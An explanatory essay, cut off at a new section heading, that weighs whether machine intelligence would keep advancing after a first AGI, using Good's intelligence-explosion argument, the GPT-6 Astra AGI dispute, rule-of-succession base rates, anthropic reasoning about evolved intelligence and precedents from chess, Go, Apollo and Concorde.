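# Whether machine intelligence would keep developing after the first AGI, and how fast

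## What would it mean for machine intelligence to stop at the first AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A single such system could draft contracts, debug software, plan laboratory experiments and learn unfamiliar jobs about as well as people do, whereas even the best chess program can only play chess. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its rivals are trying to build an AGI. If one of them succeeds, machine intelligence could stop there or keep developing, and people who expect it to keep developing disagree about whether more capable machines would arrive over decades or much faster.

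A successor is a machine intelligence more capable than the one before it, whether people, machines or both built it. The word also applies to systems below the level of AGI. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a successor to the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol because it solves puzzles that Sol could not.

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 30 of a city's last 100 building projects ran over budget, 30 per cent is a reasonable first guess for the next one. The past cases a forecaster chooses to count are called the reference class. Counting only hospitals might have given 60 per cent, so much of the argument over any base rate is about its reference class. A simple argument for expecting AGI to have successors relies on a base rate. If humans build AGI, the one technological species known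 to exist will have built another intelligence, so AGI may do the same. This argument rests on a single case, and it is not obvious which reference class that case belongs to.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. For example, a system might find a way to train models with half the computing power. Its developers could then use the freed computing power to train a better system, which might find further efficiency gains. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes machine capability grow at a rapidly rising rate. The first improved system might take two years to build, the next equal improvement one year, and the one after that six months. But progress can also slow down while AI keeps improving AI, if each efficiency gain is smaller than the last and takes longer to find.

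### Good's "ultraintelligent machine"

The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking wartime German naval ciphers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow without question and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

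Good's passage claims that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better successor and that successors would come ever faster. The first claim nearly follows from the definition, since a machine that outdoes people at everything outdoes them at designing machines (philosophers have since made this step more rigorous). The second claim doesn't follow from the definition. An ultraintelligent machine might need forty years to design a better one, and that successor might be more intelligent but face a problem that is harder by an even larger margin. An intelligence explosion requires a further premise about how quickly the difficulty of the next step grows compared with the ability to take it, and Good's passage doesn't include one.

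Good's argument also starts from a machine that far surpasses people, whereas an AGI only matches them. Machine intelligence could stop at the first AGI if neither people nor the AGI ever got further, because Good's premise would then never come true and his conclusion would not apply.

Good's "last invention" remark meant that machines would carry on inventing, so people would no longer have to. It is easy to misread as a prediction that inventing will end.

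### Whether, who and how fast

Good combines three questions in a few sentences: whether the first AGI will have a successor, who will build it, and how fast later ones will follow. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Human engineers might keep improving AGI without the machines' help, just as they have improved aircraft for a century. An AGI might also design its successor alone but take a generation to do it.

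Mixed cases are also likely, and a modest one already exists. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

Separating the questions matters mostly for interpreting evidence. If companies release a better model every few months, successors to today's systems keep appearing, but we can learn little from the releases alone about how much of the work machines did. Shorter gaps between releases don't prove that a loop has started either, because a company can also shorten them by hiring more people and buying more chips.

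Four broad outcomes are possible. One is a halt, which is stopping at the first AGI in the strict sense: no person or machine ever builds a more capable machine. Governments might forbid building one, as they have restricted nuclear technology and the bioengineering of humans. The next step might cost more than anyone will pay, or the society that built the AGI might collapse. A halt is a demanding outcome because it has to hold for everyone, forever. Development continues if one company stops and another carries on, and a ban that lapses after twenty years only delays it.

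In a plateau, machine intelligence improves for a few more generations after the first AGI and then stalls, either because the available gains run out or because people agree on a ceiling. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggest something like a ceiling in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence (machine intelligence well beyond the human level) becomes *relative to people*. Such a limit would sit above the human level and would presumably rise if people became more capable, so in practice it might lead to slow improvement instead of a plateau.

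With gradual progress, successors to the first AGI keep coming, but without runaway acceleration. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought close to this, which holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will advance as earlier technological revolutions did, from the printing press to the internet, and will give society time to adapt. The document contrasts this view with one about superintelligence. Gradual progress could still take machines far beyond human abilities, but it would take longer, and people could see more of it coming.

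The last of the four outcomes is an explosion, the only one that requires machines to do much of the building. Human researchers think at about the same speed from one generation of machines to the next, so it is hard to see how they could keep shortening the time each generation takes. An explosion could end on a plateau far above the human level. The four outcomes are therefore better understood as descriptions of periods than as final states, and someone could consistently expect ten years of gradual progress followed by an explosion.

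### Why the first AGI may have no clear date

Anyone who asks whether development stops *at* the first AGI assumes that there will be a recognisable first one. OpenAI used to assume so. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company recalls that it once expected AGI as a discontinuous moment, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that change the world. It now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". (A continuous series can still be a steep one, so this change of mind does not rule out an explosion.)

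One reason for the blur is that abilities arrive unevenly. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Scores on different tests are not on the same scale, and a low score may only mean that the test is hard. Still, a system with such uneven results has no single level to compare with a person's, and people can argue for a long time about which shortfalls disqualify it as AGI.

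The other reason is that people define AGI differently. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased it as doing *all* such work as well as people or better. Meeting the "all" version could take years longer than meeting the "most" version. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests to measure how far AI still is from AGI, defines AGI by learning rather than output. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine already trained for most existing jobs but very slow to learn new ones could meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”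 is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has slipped since it began in technical papers.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions stopped being hypothetical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched Astra. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Forlini reports that he told journalists he had once predicted one big moment, but AGI had instead come in bits and pieces, and he thought anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI could reasonably do so. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing.

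That is a softer claim than the one that spread. Kagi News, for instance, summarised the launch as OpenAI saying that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold. OpenAI's launch post claims that Astra "saturates" several difficult benchmarks, but it does not call the model AGI. The benchmarks include ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, on which OpenAI lists a score of 99.9 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them to count how many actions a typical person needs. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. This is a strong result, and ARC Prize treats it as a milestone. However, it measures only efficiency in moves. The 99.9 per cent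 run cost $18,817, while the human players were paid about $12.78 for each game they attempted.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7 per cent that way. The 99.9 per cent came from a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models and preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had run on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a large jump. The article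 also notes that Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia wrote. So if clearing ARC-AGI-3 were the mark of AGI, Astra would not be the only candidate, and the date of the first AGI would depend on whether one counts a model alone or a model with its harness.

ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated in September that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. One reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not capture how complex and open-ended the real world is. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where Astra fell well short. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves room for better evidence later. ARC Prize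 is still working out how to test several abilities, including open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which Astra would need to help build something better than itself.

The public evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns paid work, is more limited than the evidence on puzzles. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically useful work. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, summarised by The Next Web, Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks, worse by a similar amount on a benchmark weighted by economic value, and about the same on the firm's overall index. People outside OpenAI have therefore had little basis for judging that Astra outperforms humans at most paid work, though none of this shows that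 it falls short of them.

Altman has made larger claims since Astra's launch in September. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reported one on 2 November. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported another in December, when he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Altman sells these systems, and neither remark is a test result. The release of newer models is stronger evidence that development has continued. By 19 November, eleven weeks after Astra's launch, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was writing in *AI #195* about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the September model was the first AGI, development has already gone past it.

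Even that depends on what counts as more capable. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had gone backwards on many forms of usefulness, and he kept using a different model for most of his work. The definition of AGI matters more. Under a loose definition, the first AGI arrives early and ordinary product releases soon supply its successors, so the question of whether development continues is nearly trivial. Under a strict one, such as ARC Prize's, the first AGI probably still lies ahead, and nobody has yet seen what follows it. The definition matters less for the question of speed, because researchers can measure how quickly capability rises across the series of models without first agreeing on which of them was AGI.

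## If one intelligent species builds another, is a third likely?

The base-rate argument for expecting more machine intelligence after AGI has four premises:

1. Humans are the only technological species known to exist.
2. If humans build an AGI, they will have built an intelligence that matches their own, and the record will be one success in one case.
3. The record of comparable past cases is a reasonable first guess about the next case.
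4. The AGI will be the next comparable case.

It follows that the AGI will probably build another intelligence in turn. This wording is a reconstruction, but Brain reaches much the same conclusion in *The Second Intelligent Species* without counting cases. He expects AI to become the second intelligent species on Earth and then to go through versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, each leaving people further behind. He argues that the human brain proves such intelligence is possible, and that machines will speed up the making of better machines, as early microprocessors made later ones easier to design.

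The base-rate argument is about whether another intelligence would be built, and that intelligence need not be more capable than the first AGI. The only success on record would be a species building its equal. If the AGI then built its own equal, it would repeat that pattern, and machine intelligence would be no more capable than before. The argument also relies on the number of cases, not on how long each one took, so it implies nothing about speed.

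### From one success to a probability

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that we have seen it rise every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, gives the chance that the next trial succeeds after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After one success in one trial, the chance is 2/3.

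The rule starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. After one success, the probability of each rate is proportional to the rate itself, so a rate of 80 per cent becomes four times as likely as a rate of 20 per cent. The probability density of the success rate p changes from 1 to 2p, and the average of p under the new density is ∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

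The extra 1 and 2 in the formula amount to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. Jeffreys' prior instead adds half a success and half a failure, which raises the answer to 3/4. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100 per cent, so it suits someone who suspects that intelligent species either almost always build another or almost never do. A sceptic might add one success and nine failures, the Beta(1,9) prior. They would expect success one time in ten before seeing any case, and a single success would raise that only to 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

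| Prior | Chance of success before any case | After one success in one trial | Chance that the next ten all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 3/4 | about 1/3 |
| Sceptical, Beta(1,9) | 1/10 | 2/11 | about 1 in 17,000 |

The real evidence is the same in every row, so the whole spread from 18 to 75 per cent comes from the imaginary cases.

A long line of further intelligences is less likely than one more. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the AGI succeeds is 2/3. If it does, two out of two builders have succeeded, and the chance for the next rises to 3/4, then to 4/5, and so on. The product of the first k of these fractions is 2/(k + 2), which is 1/2 for two further intelligences and 1/6 for ten.

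The rising fractions are odd because the builder about to fail would make the most confident forecast. The first failure ends the line, so every builder in it looks back on an unbroken run of successes, and the last builder would look back on the longest run.

### Which cases count?

The Neanderthals and Denisovans, close relatives of modern humans, died out tens of thousands of years ago without building a thinking machine. Counting them as failures makes the record one success in three. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 2/5, which makes a third intelligence unlikely rather than likely.

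It is doubtful that the Neanderthals and other extinct hominids were fair trials. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists all the other hominids among the species that humans drove to extinction. If so, the Neanderthals had less time than humans have had. They were not independent trials either. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay about how hard intelligence is to evolve, warns against treating chimpanzees and gorillas as separate evidence, because an intelligent species tends to have intelligent relatives. By the same reasoning, three branches of one human family are closer to one case than to three.

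Casting the net wider makes the estimate collapse. The biologist Ernst Mayr did this in a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about life on other planets, which Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, recount. Mayr pointed out that only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved human intelligence. If each of those species counts as a trial in building another intelligence, the rule gives the next one a chance of about 1 in 25 billion. But an AGI is not a randomly chosen species, since practically none of the 50 billion could match people intellectually. (Sagan replied to Mayr that extrapolating from Earth is either legitimate, in which case Earth should be an average planet, or illegitimate, in which case Mayr's count is useless too.)

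Someone more hopeful could count evolution as the first builder. Evolution produced humans and humans produced AGI, so there have been two successes in two tries, which gives a probability of 3/4.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one trial. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If each century is a trial, the same history is one success after about two thousand failures, and the chance of another success in the next century is about 1 in 1,000. Even that estimate would make a third intelligence likely eventually, given enough thousands of centuries, so it differs from 2/3 mainly in how long the wait would be. The 1 in 1,000 figure also assumes that the AGI would start where people started, with stone tools.

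Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and an outcome's frequency differs between them. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs with other 60-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and each group has its own death rate. Narrowing the class until everyone in it is exactly like her doesn't help, because eventually it contains only her. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem remains even for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies, since they still need a reason to base their beliefs on one class rather than another. On his view, the basic kind of probability is conditional, meaning the probability of something *given* a class. So 2/3 and 2/5 don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different classes.

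Forecasters often choose the narrowest reference class that has enough cases to give a stable frequency. For AGI, the narrowest useful class is other AGIs, but it has no agreed members, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed, so there is no record of what AGIs go on to build. Grouping AGI with technologies would supply many more cases, but it would mean comparing a possible builder with things that have never built anything.

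### What one case can support

The rule of succession also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Draws from a well-shaken bag of marbles are exchangeable, because red followed by blue is as likely as blue followed by red. Humans and an AGI are not exchangeable in this sense. Humans could succeed and the AGI fail, but the reverse can't happen, because if humans fail there is no AGI to make the attempt.

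Unlike its human builders, an AGI would start with a working example of a machine mind, namely itself, and perhaps the records of how people built it. But its owners might forbid it to build anything, or going beyond human level might be harder than reaching it.

A defender of the 2/3 figure can answer that forecasters often use imperfect comparisons and adjust them afterwards. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) takes this approach to planets, treating Earth as representative of Earth-like planets on the principle that a sample counts as typical when there is no evidence to the contrary. With AGI there is a good deal of contrary evidence, some suggesting that 2/3 is too low and some that it is too high, so the figure doesn't work even as an upper or lower bound.

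A better defence, adapted from Good's point about machine design, is that an AGI as good as people at designing AI should be *able* to do what people did. This is right, but it doesn't rely on a base rate, and it would be just as strong if a million other species had tried to build an intelligence and failed.

A single success is evidence against very low rates, so critics of the argument go slightly too far when they also say that one case can show only that something can happen, not how often. Under the uniform prior, one success cuts the probability that the true rate is below 10 per cent from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Under the sceptical prior, it cuts that probability from 61 per cent to 26 per cent. But one success is nearly useless for telling moderate rates from high ones, because it is less than twice as probable at a rate of 90 per cent as at a rate of 50 per cent.

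Brain also makes the much larger leap from "possible" to "certain." He calls the second intelligent species guaranteed because the human brain is an existence proof. But an existence proof shows only that no law of nature forbids a thing, which leaves open whether anyone will manage to build it. This one also covers only human-level intelligence. No known object proves that matter can be more intelligent than a person, as a successor to AGI would have to be.

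Asking what follows the first AGI assumes that humans built one, but that success can still count as evidence, because it is legitimate to suppose that something happens and ask what it would show. Without that success, the uniform prior gives only 1/2 and the sceptical prior 1/10. Before tossing a coin that may be weighted, a person can ask how likely a second head would be if the first toss came up heads. Under the uniform prior, the answer is 2/3. Humans today are in the same position, because they exist and can ask about AGI whether or not they ever build one.

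An AGI that asked the same question about its own origin, however, could never find that humans had failed to build it, because it would not exist if they had. Humans also face this difficulty when they ask how hard it was for evolution to produce them.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that human evolution shows AGI to be feasible. Moravec compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out one version of the argument in steps:

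1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not extremely hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

This argument is about the first AGI, and it bears on a third intelligence only indirectly, through what it implies about how hard minds are to make.

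Shulman and Bostrom focus on the second step. They imagine one universe in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, and another in which only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both universes, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because observers can only see histories that led to observers. We therefore seem unable to tell which universe we live in just from the fact that humans evolved.

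Whether it really is unable depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people are created, each in a numbered room. Heads means ten people and tails means a thousand. Someone wakes up and learns that her room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 in 100 after tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101. A rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which hypotheses are more likely if more observers exist on them. Before she learns her room number, tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the number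 cancels that advantage exactly, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The choice between SIA and SSA greatly affects the evolutionary argument. Someone who uses SIA and starts out undecided should consider easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution. Some people see that as a reason to reject SIA, since the conclusion rests on hardly any evidence. SSA, which was supposed to deal with selection effects, gives no such boost, but it brings back the reference class problem because its answers depend on who belongs to the class. If the class in the coin example contains only people in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads.

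Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the second step, while the case under SSA is mixed, with perhaps moderate support. That support has to come from details of evolutionary history that observers were not guaranteed to see.

### How rare is evolved intelligence?

Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that the time intelligence took is so close to the total time available, because biology and the life cycles of stars run on unrelated processes. He proposed that intelligence normally takes far longer to appear than a planet stays habitable, so on the few planets where it does appear, it usually appears late.

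Hanson (1998) developed this idea in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, and Shulman and Bostrom quote his lock-picking analogy. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes about half a minute on average and the hardest a hundred hours, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks all took roughly the same time, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take these people only 0.2 or 0.3 hours. The time a step took on Earth may therefore be very weak evidence of how hard it was.

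Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put this reasoning into a statistical model. They assumed that intelligence requires up to four transitions in order: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They also assumed that once one transition has happened, the next has a constant chance per unit of time. They began with almost no view about how long each transition takes on average, allowing anything from the doubling time of a bacterium to 10 billion billion years. They then updated their estimates using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition happened in time.

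The dates ruled out very fast transitions but not very slow ones. With two transitions, there was an over 90 per cent probability that the rates were low enough to give a planet like Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time. With three or four transitions, that probability was over 99 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that humans may be the only intelligent civilisation in the observable universe if intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions.

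The weight this deserves depends heavily on the prior. If a transition is slow, the fossils fit a long average wait and an absurdly long one equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. The team checked how far they would have to restrict the prior to get a different answer. With three transitions, they had to cap each average wait at about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the probability on rates that give intelligence a better than 10 per cent chance. They considered that cap unreasonably strict, but acknowledged that adopting SIA would undermine their result. The astronomer David Kipping also applied Bayesian statistics to Earth's timeline and reached a much weaker conclusion. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports that he found odds of only 3:2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

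Other researchers doubt that there were any improbable steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that humans arrived late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They don't claim to have falsified the older model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. This weakened their result, but over 60 per cent of the probability still went to transition rates that gave intelligence less than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position, keeping the improbable steps but allowing for the hundreds of millions of years that the planet needed to respond to each one. He finds that two or three such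 steps are enough.

### What octopuses, dolphins and crows add

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, provides evidence that avoids part of the selection effect, because humans were bound to find intelligence in their own lineage but not in that of octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Dolphins are closer relatives, but *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* points out that the ancestor they share with humans was a small mammal living among the dinosaurs.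 So the evolution of clever animals from ones with very simple nervous systems was probably not extraordinarily hard.

Brett Hall, speaking on Naval's *Intelligent Species Have Risen Only Once on Planet Earth* (2021), says that wings and eyes evolved many times, but the step from a clever animal to a human, able to do mathematics or build radio telescopes, happened only once. He borrows an example from the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, in which an elephant looking back over its ancestry might conclude that evolution aims at long trunks. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this uniqueness may be weak evidence that the step is hard. The first species to reach the human level may prevent others from getting there, as humans may have done, and then every such species would find itself alone even if the step were easy.

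In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the last step to it from a crow or a chimpanzee may be hard. The common ancestor may also have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck.

Suppose that the pessimists are right and evolution almost never produces anything like a human. A third intelligence could still be likely. The pessimistic estimates concern the whole path from lifeless chemistry to people, and an AGI would not have to repeat it. Rarity would matter more for the base rate itself, because it would mean that there are probably no other civilisations nearby whose histories could add to the single case we have. It might also suggest that workable designs for minds are scarce, so that engineers would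 struggle to find better ones. But the first AGI would itself be evidence against that, since people would have found a second workable design after decades of searching, while evolution took billions of years to find the first. (A machine that learned mostly from human writing would be weaker evidence, because it would owe part of its intelligence to the original.)

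## Has development stopped after a first success before?

Past machines provide many examples of what happens after a first success. None of these machines could take over designing its successor, as an AGI might, so they are better evidence about whether development continues than about how fast it goes. The closest precedents are programs that reached human level at a single task.

### Chess and Go after the champions lost

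In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine, so IBM's development stopped at the first success. Computer chess kept improving because other programmers continued working on it.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any person had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, a program was playing at about 800 in 1957, but no program was rated above the best human until 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. Deep Blue had earlier won a six-game match, but that did not prove it was the stronger player overall. By July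 2020 the top program was rated 3,558, and Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score about 2 per cent of the available points against it.

These figures average about 43 points a year over the 49 years before programs passed the best humans and about 47 a year over the next 14, so passing the human level made almost no difference to the trend. The 1957 rating is uncertain, as AI Impacts acknowledges, but an error of 300 points would change the earlier rate by only about 6 points a year. Progress was still uneven. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. Jumps of more than ten years' progress appear to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five.

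Go programs improved much faster than chess programs after beating the best human players. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. It beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to nil in May 2017, and DeepMind then retired it from competition. That October DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero more than 1,400 Elo points above the 2016 machine. That gain took less than two years and was over twice what chess programs gained in the 14 years after 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that Go programs were still improving in 2020.

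Even very strong programs can have weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting one that another program had found.

AI Impacts also measured how long programs took to get from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* finds that the evidence from games is mostly against a popular argument that an AI that equals a dull person should soon overtake a genius. The argument is that human abilities differ very little compared with the whole range of possible intelligence, so an AI should cross the human range quickly.

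| Task | Range that programs crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a picture | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The rows are not fully comparable. The human range on ImageNet, which AI Impacts (2020) lists with the others, is much narrower than in chess. Korzekwa (2020) judges that StarCraft programs have been better than any human since 2018, but they can issue commands faster than a person's fingers can move, so speed may explain some of their advantage. Still, the three games suggest that a machine can stay within the human range for many years. By analogy, the first AGI might match an ordinary professional at most tasks and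 still need years of work to match the best. People would have plenty of reason to build a successor during that time.

The games also show that engineers can build machines that outdo every human at a task, so human ability does not set a natural limit on what humans can build. But games make this unusually easy because every game ends in a clear result. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in three days and learned from each one. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to score a research programme or a legal strategy. A general machine might therefore pass the human level more slowly in such work than in mathematics or programming, where answers are easier to check.

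### The Moon, Concorde and cloning

Some other technologies did stop developing after a first success. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. The main cause was cost. The United States had gone largely to beat the Soviet Union there, and once it had, its politicians saw little reason to keep paying. By the end of 1970, NASA had cancelled three planned landings. The Soviet Union, the only rival, gave up after all four test launches of its Moon rocket failed. Space exploration continued with robotic probes and orbiting stations, and both the United States and China now plan crewed landings, so the halt may turn out to be a long pause.

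Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It burned far more fuel per passenger than slower aircraft. Many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which left few routes where enough people would pay the fare. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. A fatal crash near Paris in 2000 and the fall in air travel after the attacks of September 2001 ended a business that was already marginal. The Soviet equivalent, the Tu-144, had carried passengers for less than a year.

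Aircraft makers kept improving airliners in those years, making them safer, cheaper to run and able to fly further, but not faster. Something similar could happen to AGI. If customers found a human-level machine good enough, developers might compete on price and reliability, and machine intelligence could level off while the industry thrived. I. J. Good would have expected otherwise, since his ultraintelligent machine would be useful for inventing everything else. Demand for intelligence does seem unlikely to run out at exactly the human level, when governments and companies would still be competing for new weapons, medicines and products.

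Human reproductive cloning differs from both cases because it has never had a confirmed first success. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Researchers have since cloned many kinds of mammal, including monkeys, but nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, and most scientists consider it wrong, partly because so many animal clones die or develop abnormally. Demand is also weak because most people who want children can have them in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to law and taboo. A similar taboo did not prevent gene editing in humans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

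AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for better precedents for a deliberate halt. It looks for cases where someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. The Moon landings don't count, because the United States stopped to save its own money. Concorde counts only in part, because the noise harmed other people but the airlines paid for the fuel. Cloning comes closest, although it isn't clear that anyone would have gained much from it. A company that stopped at AGI to protect the public would be giving up far more than anyone did in these three cases, so they are weak evidence that it would stop.

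A lack of money does not seem to be an obstacle at the moment either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest listing in history. Investors might lose interest later, as Congress did in the Moon, but they would all have to do so for development to stop.

### Why one company stopping is not enough

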